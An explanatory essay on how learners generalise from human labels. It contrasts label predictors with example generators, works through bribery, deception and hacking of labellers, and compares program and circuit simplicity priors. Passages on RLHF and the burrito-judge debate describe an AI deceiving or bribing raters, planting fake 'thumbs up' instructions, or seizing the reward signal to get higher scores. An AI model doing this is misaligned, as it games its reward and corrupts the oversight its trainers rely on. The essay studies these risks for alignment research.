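# How learners generalise from human labels when the labellers can be bribed, deceived or hacked

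## Labels, labellers and rules that fit the same data

People train many machine-learning systems on labelled examples, such as a photo with the word "apple" or an answer with a score of four out of five. A training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The system may learn a rule about the thing the label names, such as whether the photo shows an apple, or a rule about people, such as whether a person looking at the photo would write "apple". The two rules agree as long as the labellers are reliable, but disagree once someone pays the labellers to mislabel, shows them misleading evidence, or shows them something that influences them while bypassing their judgement. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), described this contrast in a 2015 post called "Two kinds of generalization".

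The setting is supervised learning. In an early description by Utgoff and Mitchell, from a 1982 conference paper, a trainer presents a series of instances and marks each as a positive or negative instance of some concept, and the learner has to work out the concept. In current notation, the training set is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. The aim is a low error rate on inputs outside the list. A labeller is a person whose judgements supply the labels.

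Training pairs are drawn from the training distribution, which determines which inputs appear, how often, and with what labels. The deployment distribution is the same thing for the inputs that arrive once the system is in use. Developers usually test a system on examples held back from the training distribution, so a good result is evidence about how it will handle more data of the same kind, but only weak evidence about how it will handle anything else. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has seen only ordinary forks. It is quite likely to misclassify a fork with two tines or six, and people may hesitate over one too.

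### Counting the rules that fit

Many different rules can fit the same set of labels. For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white images that are two pixels wide and two pixels high. A yes-or-no classifier gives one answer for each image, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classifiers. If a labeller labels ten of the images, six are left unlabelled, and 2⁶ = 64 classifiers agree with all ten labels. For each unlabelled image, 32 of those classifiers output yes and 32 output no. The ten labels therefore give the learner no information about the unlabelled images unless it has some reason to favour certain classifiers over others.

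In *Magical Categories*, an essay on teaching values to machines by example, Eliezer Yudkowsky does the same count for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of possible classifiers is 2 raised to that number. A labeller would have to label every possible image to single out one classifier by data alone. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

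Inductive bias is a learner's preference among rules that fit the training data equally well. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). Bias in this sense is not a fault, since a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen (Riddle 1998, course notes).

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, ran a version of the count as an experiment. Their inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, which allow 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) yes-or-no functions. Labels for 64 of the inputs left 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions that fitted. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Neural networks did much better when the function behind the labels was simple. The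 researchers then weakened the networks' bias towards simple functions by widening the spread of their starting weights, and performance on simple functions fell sharply. Every learner did badly when the function was very complex.

The counting argument shows that something besides the data determines which rule a learner adopts, but it doesn't estimate how often that rule is the wrong one. A character in *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, points out that a similar count would "prove" that neural networks always overfit, since functions that generalise badly vastly outnumber those that generalise well. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), common architectures and training methods strongly favour simple, compressible functions among those that fit the data. Whether this bias helps depends on whether the rule the trainer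 wanted is among the simple ones.

### Rules that agree in training and part later

The standard illustration of this is a parable that may be untrue. In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classified all 100 photos they had held back for testing. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photos had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell a different version, with Soviet tanks in sunshine and American ones under cloud. They add a better-attested case that they heard from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich.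 His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier sorted the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts a finding that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the network was partly detecting what doctors had already concluded. The ink would be missing in deployment, where the network is supposed to help doctors reach that conclusion.

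Models with the same architecture can learn different rules from the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and health records.

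BERT is small by present standards, and larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random starting point. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. But even runs that agree with each other could all have learned a rule the trainer didn't intend.

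Yudkowsky's main example is based on a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build the result into more capable machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with smiles in one class and frowns, cats, a boat and a car in the other. Years later, the system encounters a microscopic smiley face made of molecules. A rule that counts it as a smile and a rule that doesn't would both fit every training example. Hibbard objected that a superintelligent recogniser would be more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by such a thing. Yudkowsky answers that telling a molecular smiley from a human face is trivial, since the pixels differ, but that the training photos can't settle whether it should count as a smile, because that depends on what the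 user wanted.

He describes training labels as a shadow of the process that caused them. In that process, a person looks at the photo, forms a belief and writes a word. A rule that predicts what this person would write therefore always fits the labels. Where the labels contain mistakes, it can fit them better than the rule the trainer wanted.

### Modelling the label or modelling the input

Statisticians distinguish discriminative classifiers from generative ones. A discriminative model estimates the probability of each label given the input, P(label | input), without modelling how the inputs are distributed. A generative model estimates the probability of the input given each label, P(input | label), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. Suppose half the photos in a collection show apples and half show pears, and a generative model gives a particular photo a probability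 of 3 in 1,000 among apples and 1 in 1,000 among pears. The probability that the photo shows an apple is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Christiano compares a related pair of learners, a label predictor and an example generator. The label predictor predicts what a person would say about an input. The example generator models how inputs arise from what they depict, and labels an input with the description that best accounts for it. This pair does not quite match the earlier one, because a generative model trained on photos sorted by their human labels learns what photos labelled "apple" look like, including the mislabelled ones. It gives a rule about apples only if its descriptions refer to the fruit itself.

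### Random errors, systematic errors and manipulation

A labeller sorting photos of dogs and wolves might click the wrong label by accident on one photo in fifty. If nothing in the photos predicts these slips, then given enough photos, no rule will match the labels better than the correct one. Another labeller might write "wolf" on every husky photographed in snow. This error is systematic, meaning that the input predicts it, so a rule that reproduces the error matches the labels better than the correct rule does.

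*AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their answers is a psychological model that includes those errors. This is hard to dispute as a claim about the best predictor, but it leaves open whether a real network with limited data learns that predictor. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue calls this a complicated empirical question that "in the limit" philosophy cannot settle.

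Labellers make systematic errors on their own. Other people, or the system being trained, can also cause such errors in three ways.

A bribed labeller has a motive to mislabel. For example, a restaurant offers a free dessert for a five-star review, and a customer who thought the meal was mediocre gives it five stars. The label is insincere because the customer knows the true answer and gives a different one. Threats belong in the same category because they also give the labeller a motive to mislabel.

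A deceived labeller has seen misleading evidence. For example, a seller winds back a used car's odometer, and the buyer describes the car as low-mileage. The buyer is sincere and may have reasoned well from what they saw. Better evidence, such as an old service record, would change the label.

A hacked labeller has encountered an input that bypasses their judgement. Optical illusions are a mild everyday example: two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, so a person who glances at them says one is longer. MIRI's list cites illusions, afterimages and hypnosis as signs of how poorly people understand what can affect a brain. A hacked labeller is also usually sincere, because the label reports how things seem to them. But that impression did not come from weighing evidence, and more evidence may not remove it, just as the lines still look unequal after someone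 has measured them. In an extreme case, the input would make the labeller press a key without forming any opinion.

A check on honesty would therefore catch the bribed reviewer but not the car buyer. All three kinds of error are systematic when the input contains a sign of the manipulation. Even if the review never mentions the dessert, the errors follow a pattern, because the restaurant's name predicts the extra stars.

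### From ratings to rewards

A photo classifier cannot cause such errors during ordinary training, because people wrote its labels beforehand and its outputs cannot alter them. Once it is in use, outsiders may still choose inputs that mislead it. Taylor and colleagues mention the similar case of spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a score, r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters'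 choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model learns to predict what raters will say, so if raters tend to prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, it gives confident answers higher scores. Unlike the photo classifier, the chatbot produces what the raters judge. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and an answer can raise it by being good or by manipulating the rater. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that one way to get a high reward from human operators is to deceive, corrupt or replace them.

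The Cold Takes blog's appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, an argument about AI takeover, describe how an imagined AI system called Alex might deceive or bribe people to get better ratings. Alex might disguise an output as routine instructions telling raters to press "thumbs up" as an attention check, or offer an employee ideas that would earn a promotion in exchange for altered scores. The appendices treat these scenarios as more speculative than softer ways of playing to human biases, which require only answers that raters wrongly like.

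When several rules fit the labels, the amount of data, as well as the kind, may affect which rule a learner ends up with. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the complex one predicts the data well enough to make up for its longer description. They found this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. If it holds for human labels, modelling the labeller's mistakes would not improve predictions enough to justify the longer description when the mistakes are few, but could as they accumulate. That depends on the learner, because a rule about people may have a short description for one learner and a long one for another.

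## Predicting the label versus generating the example

Christiano's "Two kinds of generalization" compares two systems that label videos. According to a summary in the comments on *and all the shoggoths merely players*, one is a label predictor and the other is an example generator that works roughly like a human brain. They differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The label predictor might label this video an apple, because a person might.

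The summary describes the label predictor as reasoning about the human, and the example generator as reasoning with a model much like the human's own. A label predictor has to predict the person's behaviour, so anything that affects which key the person presses is relevant, including money and fear. The example generator works out what kind of scene would look like the image on the screen, as a person looking at it would, but doesn't model the person. Someone who takes the $100 first sees a written sign and then types "apple" for the money, and the generator reproduces only the first step. Christiano expected a search over simple Turing machines (idealised computer programs) to produce the label predictor and a search over small circuits to produce the generator.

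### The bribe in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people would take the bribe. An accurate label predictor then gives "apple" a probability of 0.6, and if it has to choose one label, it chooses "apple".

The example generator compares two explanations of the video: the camera filmed an apple, or it filmed a written sign. Suppose apples are ten times as common in videos as written signs, but the probability of a video like this one is 10⁻⁶ given a sign and only 10⁻¹² given an apple. By Bayes' rule,

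P(apple | video) = (10 × 10⁻¹²) / (10 × 10⁻¹² + 1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The generator assigns "apple" a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so it outputs "sign". If the offer rose to $10,000, more people would take it, and the label predictor's probability for "apple" would rise. The generator's probability would barely change, because the object would still be a sign.

Training can work against the generator. Log loss, a common way to score predictions, is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the label the person chose. On bribe videos, the label predictor's average loss is about 0.67 and the generator's is about 6.9, so a trainer who scores both against the labels would conclude that the generator is much worse. If the training set contains no bribes, the trainer can't tell the two systems apart by their scores.

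### What "apple" stands for

The calculation assumed that the generator's "apple" means the fruit, but a generative model trained on labelled videos may learn a different meaning. Suppose a training set has 1,000 videos of apples, all labelled "apple", and 200 videos of ordinary signs, all labelled "sign". It also has 100 videos that offer the bribe, of which people labelled 60 "apple" and 40 "sign".

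A generative model that fits these pairs perfectly learns the mislabelled videos too. Of the 1,060 videos with the label "apple", 60 are bribes, or about 5.7%. Of the 240 with the label "sign", 40 are bribes, or about 16.7%. For a bribe video, Bayes' rule then gives

P("apple" | video) = (1,060 × 60/1,060) / (1,060 × 60/1,060 + 240 × 40/240) = 60/100 = 0.6.

A complete account of how often videos and labels occur together fixes the probability of each label for each video. A generative model that learns this account therefore gives exactly the same label probabilities as the label predictor, whatever the frequencies are, so switching from a discriminative model to a generative one does not by itself protect a learner from bribes.

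The protection comes from what the variable "apple" refers to. For example, a model might have three variables: the scene, the video and the label. The scene causes the video, and the video causes the label, together with the labeller's eyesight, motives and mood. A system with this model can correctly infer both that the scene almost certainly contains no apple and that the label will be "apple" with probability 0.6. Its behaviour depends on which of these inferences training has connected to its output. Similarly, training a question-answering system could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

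Yudkowsky described the problem in similar terms on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, and called it "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". The difficulty is getting a system that is learning the concept "glove" to focus on gloves, rather than on the user's decision to call something a glove or on anything that presses the glove-labelling button. His Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* argues that a concept should apply to the causes of sensory data, such as the objects in front of a camera, rather than to the images.

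If every training video is honest, the learner's inductive bias determines whether it learns to identify the fruit or predict the label. The learner's knowledge also matters. A crude label predictor that connects round red shapes with the word "apple" has no information about money, so it would not make the error of labelling the bribe an apple. The bribe works only on a system that can predict how people respond to money and uses this prediction to choose its output.

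Commenters on the LessWrong dialogue disagree about how likely that is. One side argues that the link between the offer and the label is easy to learn, since humans see it at once and a system that couldn't would be missing something basic. The other side accepts that GPT-4 could explain bribery when asked, but attributes this to the reasoning about bribes in its training text. On this view, a model can describe how a bribe works without using the idea to get better ratings. The first argument gives good reason to expect capable systems to know about bribes, but it doesn't establish that their labels will depend on that knowledge.

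### Wax apples and flashing lights

Bribery may be the least practical way to get a false label. One participant in the same comments describes a Boy Scouts exercise in which people tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. The participant remembers only two people succeeding, one by handing over a dollar and the other by tricking their partner into thinking the exercise had ended. Threats and empty promises failed. The participant concludes that deceiving people is much easier than bribing them, unless one can pay on the spot. This is only an anecdote, but a system that produces text can't pay on the spot.

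A wax apple is a simple case of deception. Suppose 95% of people who watch a video of one say "apple". The label predictor gives "apple" a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that real apples are 99 times as common in videos as wax ones, and that the two look the same on film. The example generator can only use how common each is, so it gives a real apple a probability of 0.99. Both systems are wrong, and the generator is slightly more confident.

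The generator does better only if it uses evidence that people miss. Suppose the wax has a faint seam, which makes the video 1,000 times as likely to come from a wax apple as from a real one. The generator's probability for a real apple falls to 99/(99 + 1,000), or about 9%. If people overlook the seam, 95% of them still say "apple", and an accurate label predictor still gives that label a probability of 95%.

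This is a problem for reasoning with a model like the human's, because a generator that closely resembles human perception will also overlook the seam. A commenter on the dialogue similarly objects that a system imitating human thinking can't do better than humans. The objection is weaker against a generator that learns from the videos themselves, since these may contain patterns no labeller has noticed. But such a generator may also divide the world into categories that people don't use, and someone then has to work out which of these the word "apple" refers to. If labellers called wax apples "apple" throughout training, the closest match may be "apple-shaped object".

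In a case of hacking, a pattern of flashing lights might make 90% of viewers press the "apple" key. An accurate label predictor would give "apple" a probability of 0.9. The generator does much better, because lamps often produce videos of flashing lights and apples rarely do. Again, this advantage depends on how closely the generator copies human perception. A generator that judges the lengths of lines as people do would also misjudge the two lines with arrowheads.

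A generator can also fail for reasons unrelated to people. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations on the generator's list. Suppose the list contains apples and pears but no signs, and the bribe video has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ given an apple and 10⁻³³ given a pear. If apples and pears are equally common, the generator assigns a 99.9% probability to the video showing an apple. A designer could guard against this by making the system decline to answer when even its best explanation fits very badly, but that requires probabilities that are reliable for strange inputs as well as ordinary ones.

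A learned generator may also not have the model its designers had in mind. One character in *and all the shoggoths merely players* expects any function that training finds for a messy task to have odd regions, where inputs look typical to the AI system but not to people. The character also expects a powerful search to find these inputs. The other character replies that many of the inputs that fool image classifiers exploit features that do help predict the label, even though people don't notice them. This makes the errors look easier to correct with further training, but a system already in use would still make them.

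### Searching for a high score

The systems described so far label videos they are given. A system can also search for the video with the highest score, which makes the label predictor's errors matter much more. Suppose 99% of people label a clear video of an apple correctly and 1% press the wrong key by accident. The $100 offer scores only 60%, so the search would not select it. But a believable offer of $1 million might score 99.9%, higher than any real apple. The summary of Christiano's post makes this point about an arbitrarily powerful search for inputs that the classifier labels "apple". Such offers may be extremely rare among real videos, but the search can still select them because it ranks videos only by score.

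If a generator has learned about apples, it produces videos in proportion to how often apples give rise to them, so nearly all of its samples show ordinary apples. But a generator that fitted the labelled pairs perfectly would produce a bribe in about one of every 18 samples for the label "apple", since 60 of its 1,060 examples were bribes.

Searching with a generator can also give strange results. The video with the highest P(apple | video) is the one that most completely rules out other explanations. It may show an apple that exaggerates every feature distinguishing apples from pears, much as a caricature can be easier to recognise than a photograph.

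Filtering samples is a middle course between sampling and searching. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Ziegler describes a system in which the researchers left the generator unchanged and added a classifier to filter its outputs. To get a safe output, a user keeps drawing samples until the classifier accepts one.

The classifier's acceptance rate limits the damage its errors can do. If it accepts one sample in ten, filtering can make any particular output at most ten times as likely as before, so a misleading output with a chance of one in a billion would then have a chance of at most one in 100 million. If it accepts only one sample in a million, the same output could have a chance of up to one in a thousand. As the filter becomes stricter, the process becomes more like a search, and the classifier's mistakes matter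 more.

### The most face-like face

An online argument about whether machines can learn human values centred on the difference between sampling and searching. One side argued that neural networks had learned to produce convincing human faces from examples, and nothing important seemed to be missing, so perhaps they could learn values in the same way. This was a reply to older arguments about the complexity of human values, which had suggested that a learned model of something so intricate would leave out a vital feature.

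Critics of the analogy replied that the test should be the most face-like image possible, which they expected to look nothing like a person. A defender responded with an image from StyleGAN2-ADA, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. When all the numbers were set to zero, which is the most probable input, the network produced an ordinary human face.

The critics considered this the wrong test. In systems like StyleGAN, a generator learns to make pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The critics took "most face-like" to mean the picture that gets the highest score from a discriminator or a classifier. They had in mind something like the "deep dream" images that researchers made by altering pictures to raise a network's scores, in which shapes dissolve into strange detail. One critic predicted that the top-scoring face would look at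 least as strange, but admitted they hadn't tried it. The same critic expected strange faces to appear if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator against it.

The critics used essays to explain why they cared about the top score. The most probable essay would be a single word or, after an adjustment for length, one word repeated. Someone who wants a very good essay wants the one that scores highest on some measure of quality instead. The defenders answered that such a measure isn't enough to produce an essay, because telling good essays from bad ones takes less information than writing one. In practice, developers combine the two approaches, so that the system draws from the essays a person might write but favours the good ones.

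The critics agreed that staying close to realistic examples keeps the results sensible, but argued that it sacrifices quality for typicality. This loss is hard to see with faces because they are common in collections of photographs. To test this, one critic proposed training an image generator on every kind of picture except faces, then using a face classifier to steer it towards faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get.

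The StyleGAN image is fair evidence that the generator had learned what faces look like, but the critics were asking about the discriminator's highest-scoring image, which it doesn't show. The critics' own case rests on deep dream images and untested predictions. Much of the disagreement depends on what people will ask AI systems to do. Sampling is enough to produce an ordinary video of an apple. To design a machine that nobody has designed before, a system may have to search beyond past examples, and the score would then have to stay accurate for the highest-scoring designs. One defender doubted that alignment needs a score that stays accurate under every possible search.

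A critic then argued that replacing the learned discriminator with perfectly diligent human labellers would still not be enough. People can misjudge whether an outcome is good, and it might be easier for a system to build a convincing fake than to do a difficult job. The labellers would have to make cheating at least as hard as doing the job.

### Judging burritos and making them

In March 2016, Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed how good such a judge needs to be, in comments on Arbital. They used the example of an AI system that has to make a safe burrito after being shown some burritos. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* points out that if the trainer includes a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, the system may still fail to avoid ricin, and adding ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky proposed using a conservative concept, one that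 is fairly simple but includes as few things as possible beyond the positive examples.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates conservative concepts with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is also simple, but more conservative because it excludes 1,001. A list of the four positive examples would be safer still, but it isn't simple and would never let the system make anything new. A conservative concept of smiles might restrict the system to smiles on human heads, which would exclude the tiny molecular smiley. The page adds that this doesn't necessarily solve everything.

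Christiano (2016) replied by distinguishing two approaches. The trainer might hope that the system extends the concept "burrito" to new cases in the intended way, which Christiano said he felt hopeless about. Alternatively, the trainer could define a burrito as whatever a particular judge would identify as one, given enough time, where the judge is a process that someone can actually run. The remaining risk is that the system mispredicts the judge's verdict. If it can learn which things the judge would definitely accept, it can get a high reward by making those, so designers needn't build in conservatism separately.

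The second approach accepts a rule about the labeller and relies on improving them, which would be dangerous if the labeller takes bribes. Christiano later sounded less hopeless about getting the intended generalisation. In another online discussion, he wrote that he often argued the chance of a good generalisation was at least 25% or 50% if people really tried, and that he was also happy to tell optimists it was at most 50% or 75%.

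Yudkowsky doubted that defining the perfect judge was easier than extending the concept cautiously. A definition that covered every poison people could detect with enough computing power might need a theory of what idealised humans would advise. He compared the proposal to a claim that predicting a top professional's Go moves is easier than producing moves of that quality. He thought this was clearly false, since anyone who could reliably predict the moves could play them, and suspected that he had misunderstood Christiano. He asked whether the judge was supposed to be immune to a system that bypassed its judgement by seizing control of the reward signal, or deceived it with poisons the system's builders had never heard of.

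Christiano answered that the main question was whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos. He thought modestly more powerful was probably enough. If the judge examines only 1% of burritos, it can spend 50 times as much on each examination as the producer spends on making one, and the average cost of judging is still only 0.01 × 50, or half the cost of production. He thought that simply asking the judge for a verdict wouldn't be enough. He expected researchers to find a strategy that let the judge win, and called finding one the biggest open problem for his approach.

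Occasional checks miss most rare errors. If one burrito in 1,000 is poisoned and the judge examines one in 100 at random, the judge will see a poisoned one only about once in every 100,000 burritos. A stronger judge would still miss the poisoned burritos it doesn't examine.

In another comment on Arbital, Christiano suggested that the system should consider several possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to "a filled tortilla" and 30% to "a tortilla filled with beans". An ordinary bean burrito satisfies both meanings, so its probability of being a burrito is already 100%. The system gains nothing by making it enormous, whereas a score for burrito-likeness with no upper limit might keep rewarding extremes. Christiano acknowledged that the method needs a good set of possible meanings. If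 none of them excludes poison, a poisoned bean burrito also gets 100%. Yudkowsky doubted that the suggestion was equivalent to a conservative concept. He said that if fresh burritos were the positive examples and stale ones the negative, the simplest concept that fits might lead the system to maximise the chance of a favourable classification.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, later gave a more general reason to hope that the judge can keep up. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that evaluation is easier than generation. People often miss bugs in code, for example, but if a language model points to a line and gives an input that makes the code fail, checking this is much easier than finding the bug alone.

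The example shows that a judge with help can confirm a particular bug. But to reward code for being secure, the judge has to confirm that no bugs remain, which is a different task. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue imagines a programmer system that becomes better than its evaluators at spotting vulnerabilities. Code with flaws that the evaluators can't see then gets the same top reward as code with no flaws.

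## Simplicity measured in programs and in circuits

Christiano predicted that a search over simple programs would tend to find a label predictor, and that a search over small circuits would tend to find an example generator. Both searches look for the simplest rule that fits the labels. The program search measures simplicity by the number of instructions in the program, however often the computer has to repeat them, whereas the circuit search counts every operation, including repeats.

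### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program prior gives each rule a starting weight of 2^−K, so every extra bit halves the weight. A rule whose shortest program is 100 bits long starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of a rule whose shortest program is 110 bits long.

The halving follows from a counting argument in *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post written at the AI company Goodfire. Suppose a learner picks a 120-bit program at random. The first rule's 100-bit program leaves 20 bits that can hold anything, so 2²⁰ of the 120-bit programs compute that rule. Only 2¹⁰ compute the second rule, whose program is 110 bits long. The learner therefore picks the first rule 1,024 times as often, although nobody designed it to favour short programs.

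Ray Solomonoff based a theory of prediction on such weights in 1964. No computer can follow the theory exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. The weights also depend on the programming language. Translating between languages adds a fixed number of bits, which matters little when there is plenty of data. With limited data, someone could choose a language that makes almost any rule look simple. For example, a language with a built-in command for "what would a person say?" would make the label predictor very short. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) describes this freedom to choose the language as the theory's main limitation.

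### Running time and circuit size

A Boolean circuit is a set of connected gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit has no loops, so a calculation that repeats a step a thousand times needs a thousand copies of the gates for that step.

A program can repeat the same instructions many times, so a short program can run for a very long time. The rules of chess, with an instruction to examine every possible continuation, fit in a few pages of code. That program would play perfectly, but no existing computer could finish working out its first move.

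A designer can convert a program into a circuit by laying out its steps one after another. A program that runs for T steps can reach at most about T memory cells, so a circuit with T layers, each containing one small block of gates per cell, can reproduce the whole run with about T² blocks. For 1,000 steps, that is a million blocks. A smaller construction needs only about T log T gates.

The running time therefore sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest equivalent circuit, but no lower limit. A program that counts to a billion and then always answers "no" takes more than a billion steps, but an equivalent circuit needs hardly any gates.

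Converting a circuit into a program is easier, since the program can list the circuit's gates. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, two bits identify a gate's type and ten bits identify each of its two inputs, so the list takes about 22 × 1,000 = 22,000 bits. A fairly short program can therefore compute anything a small circuit can, but the reverse need not be true.

*PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares a learner that chooses the shortest program that fits the labels with one that chooses the circuit with the shortest description. For some functions of n input bits, the circuit learner needs more examples by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ/n (about 36 million for n = 30). The programs in these cases are very slow because they work through lists of functions and circuits.

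The researchers then limited programs to nᶜ steps, for a fixed power c. The largest advantage their method could guarantee for programs then grew no faster than nᶜ(log n)². Both results ignore the enormous amount of computation needed in practice to find the shortest description.

### Deriving the prediction

We can reconstruct Christiano's prediction from these differences. Suppose people have labelled videos of thousands of kinds of object. A rule about the objects has to tell apples from pears and gloves from mittens, and draw the boundaries where people draw them. Each new category makes the program that implements the rule longer.

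A program can avoid most of this detail by specifying the labeller, whose brain already contains the categories. At the extreme, the program consists of the laws of physics, a starting state, an address for the labeller, and an instruction to report which key the labeller presses. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that the central formula of the Standard Model, the theory of particle physics, fits on a single page.

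The address may be short too. Picking out one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe takes log₂(10⁸⁰) ≈ 266 bits. The address would be much longer if the program also had to record the outcomes of a great many chance events, and nobody knows how long it would be in total. But the program wouldn't grow if people labelled another thousand kinds of object.

This program is a label predictor, because the key press depends on the labeller's motives as well as on what they see. A program that used the same simulation to implement a rule about objects would have to find the labeller's belief about the scene in the simulated brain and output that. The key press is probably easier to specify than the belief.

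The program would take an extremely long time to run, but a program prior doesn't penalise running time. In a circuit, every simulated event needs its own gates, so a circuit that simulated physics would be far too large. A circuit could still model the labeller more directly, with gates for recognising objects, reading an offer of $100 and working out how a person would respond. But a circuit with only the gates for recognising objects is smaller and fits honest training videos equally well, so a search for the smallest circuit discards the other gates.

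This argument is a reason to expect that the smallest circuit won't contain a complete model of the labeller. It doesn't establish that the circuit will be an example generator, because an even smaller circuit might use a shortcut that fits every label, such as the weather in the tank parable. The argument about programs also depends on the task, because a direct rule for a few simple categories could be shorter than any specification of a person.

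Speed priors fall between the two measures. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the original version as an alternative to Solomonoff's uncomputable weights. It penalises a program by roughly its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The penalty for time is mild. Running for 10¹²⁰ steps adds only about 399 bits, so the program that simulates physics might still get the most weight. A penalty proportional to running time would exclude it. Whether a speed prior protects a learner from modelling the labeller therefore depends on how steeply the penalty rises with running time.

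Speed priors are also hard to use. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proposed a variant that a computer can calculate, but only in doubly exponential time, meaning that the number of steps grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of length n.

### A thousand errors in a million labels

The derivation assumed that the training videos were accurate. When the labels contain systematic errors, a model of the labeller has a second advantage because it accounts for them. An example calculation illustrates the size of this advantage.

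Suppose people answer "does this video show an apple?" for a million videos and get 1,000 of them wrong. A learner can describe all the labels in two parts: a rule, followed by a list of the exceptions. Since every answer is yes or no, identifying the mistaken answers is enough to correct them. The number of ways to choose 1,000 videos from a million is the binomial coefficient C(1,000,000, 1,000), so the list takes

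log₂ C(1,000,000, 1,000) ≈ 11,400 bits,

or about 11.4 bits for each error. A model of the labeller that predicts all 1,000 errors needs no list. It gives the shorter description if it adds fewer than 11,400 bits to the rule about apples.

If the labels contain no errors, there is no list of errors to eliminate, so a labeller model that adds any bits makes the total description longer. With more errors, the list grows while the model stays the same length. The table assumes that the model adds 50,000 bits.

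| Errors in a million labels | Bits needed to list them | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rule about apples |
| 100 | 1,470 | Rule about apples, with a list |
| 1,000 | 11,400 | Rule about apples, with a list |
| 10,000 | 80,800 | Model of the labeller |
| 100,000 | 469,000 | Model of the labeller |

More data has the same effect as a higher error rate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, each further million labels adds about 11,400 bits to the list, and the 50,000-bit model becomes shorter than the list once there are more than about 4.4 million labels. Careful labelling therefore only delays the switch, unless the remaining errors are random. A model of the labeller can't predict random errors, so it would need a list of them too.

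The model also saves fewer bits if it predicts errors only with some probability. If 60% of people take a bribe, a learner that uses this rate still needs about 0.97 bits per bribe video to record whether the labeller took it.

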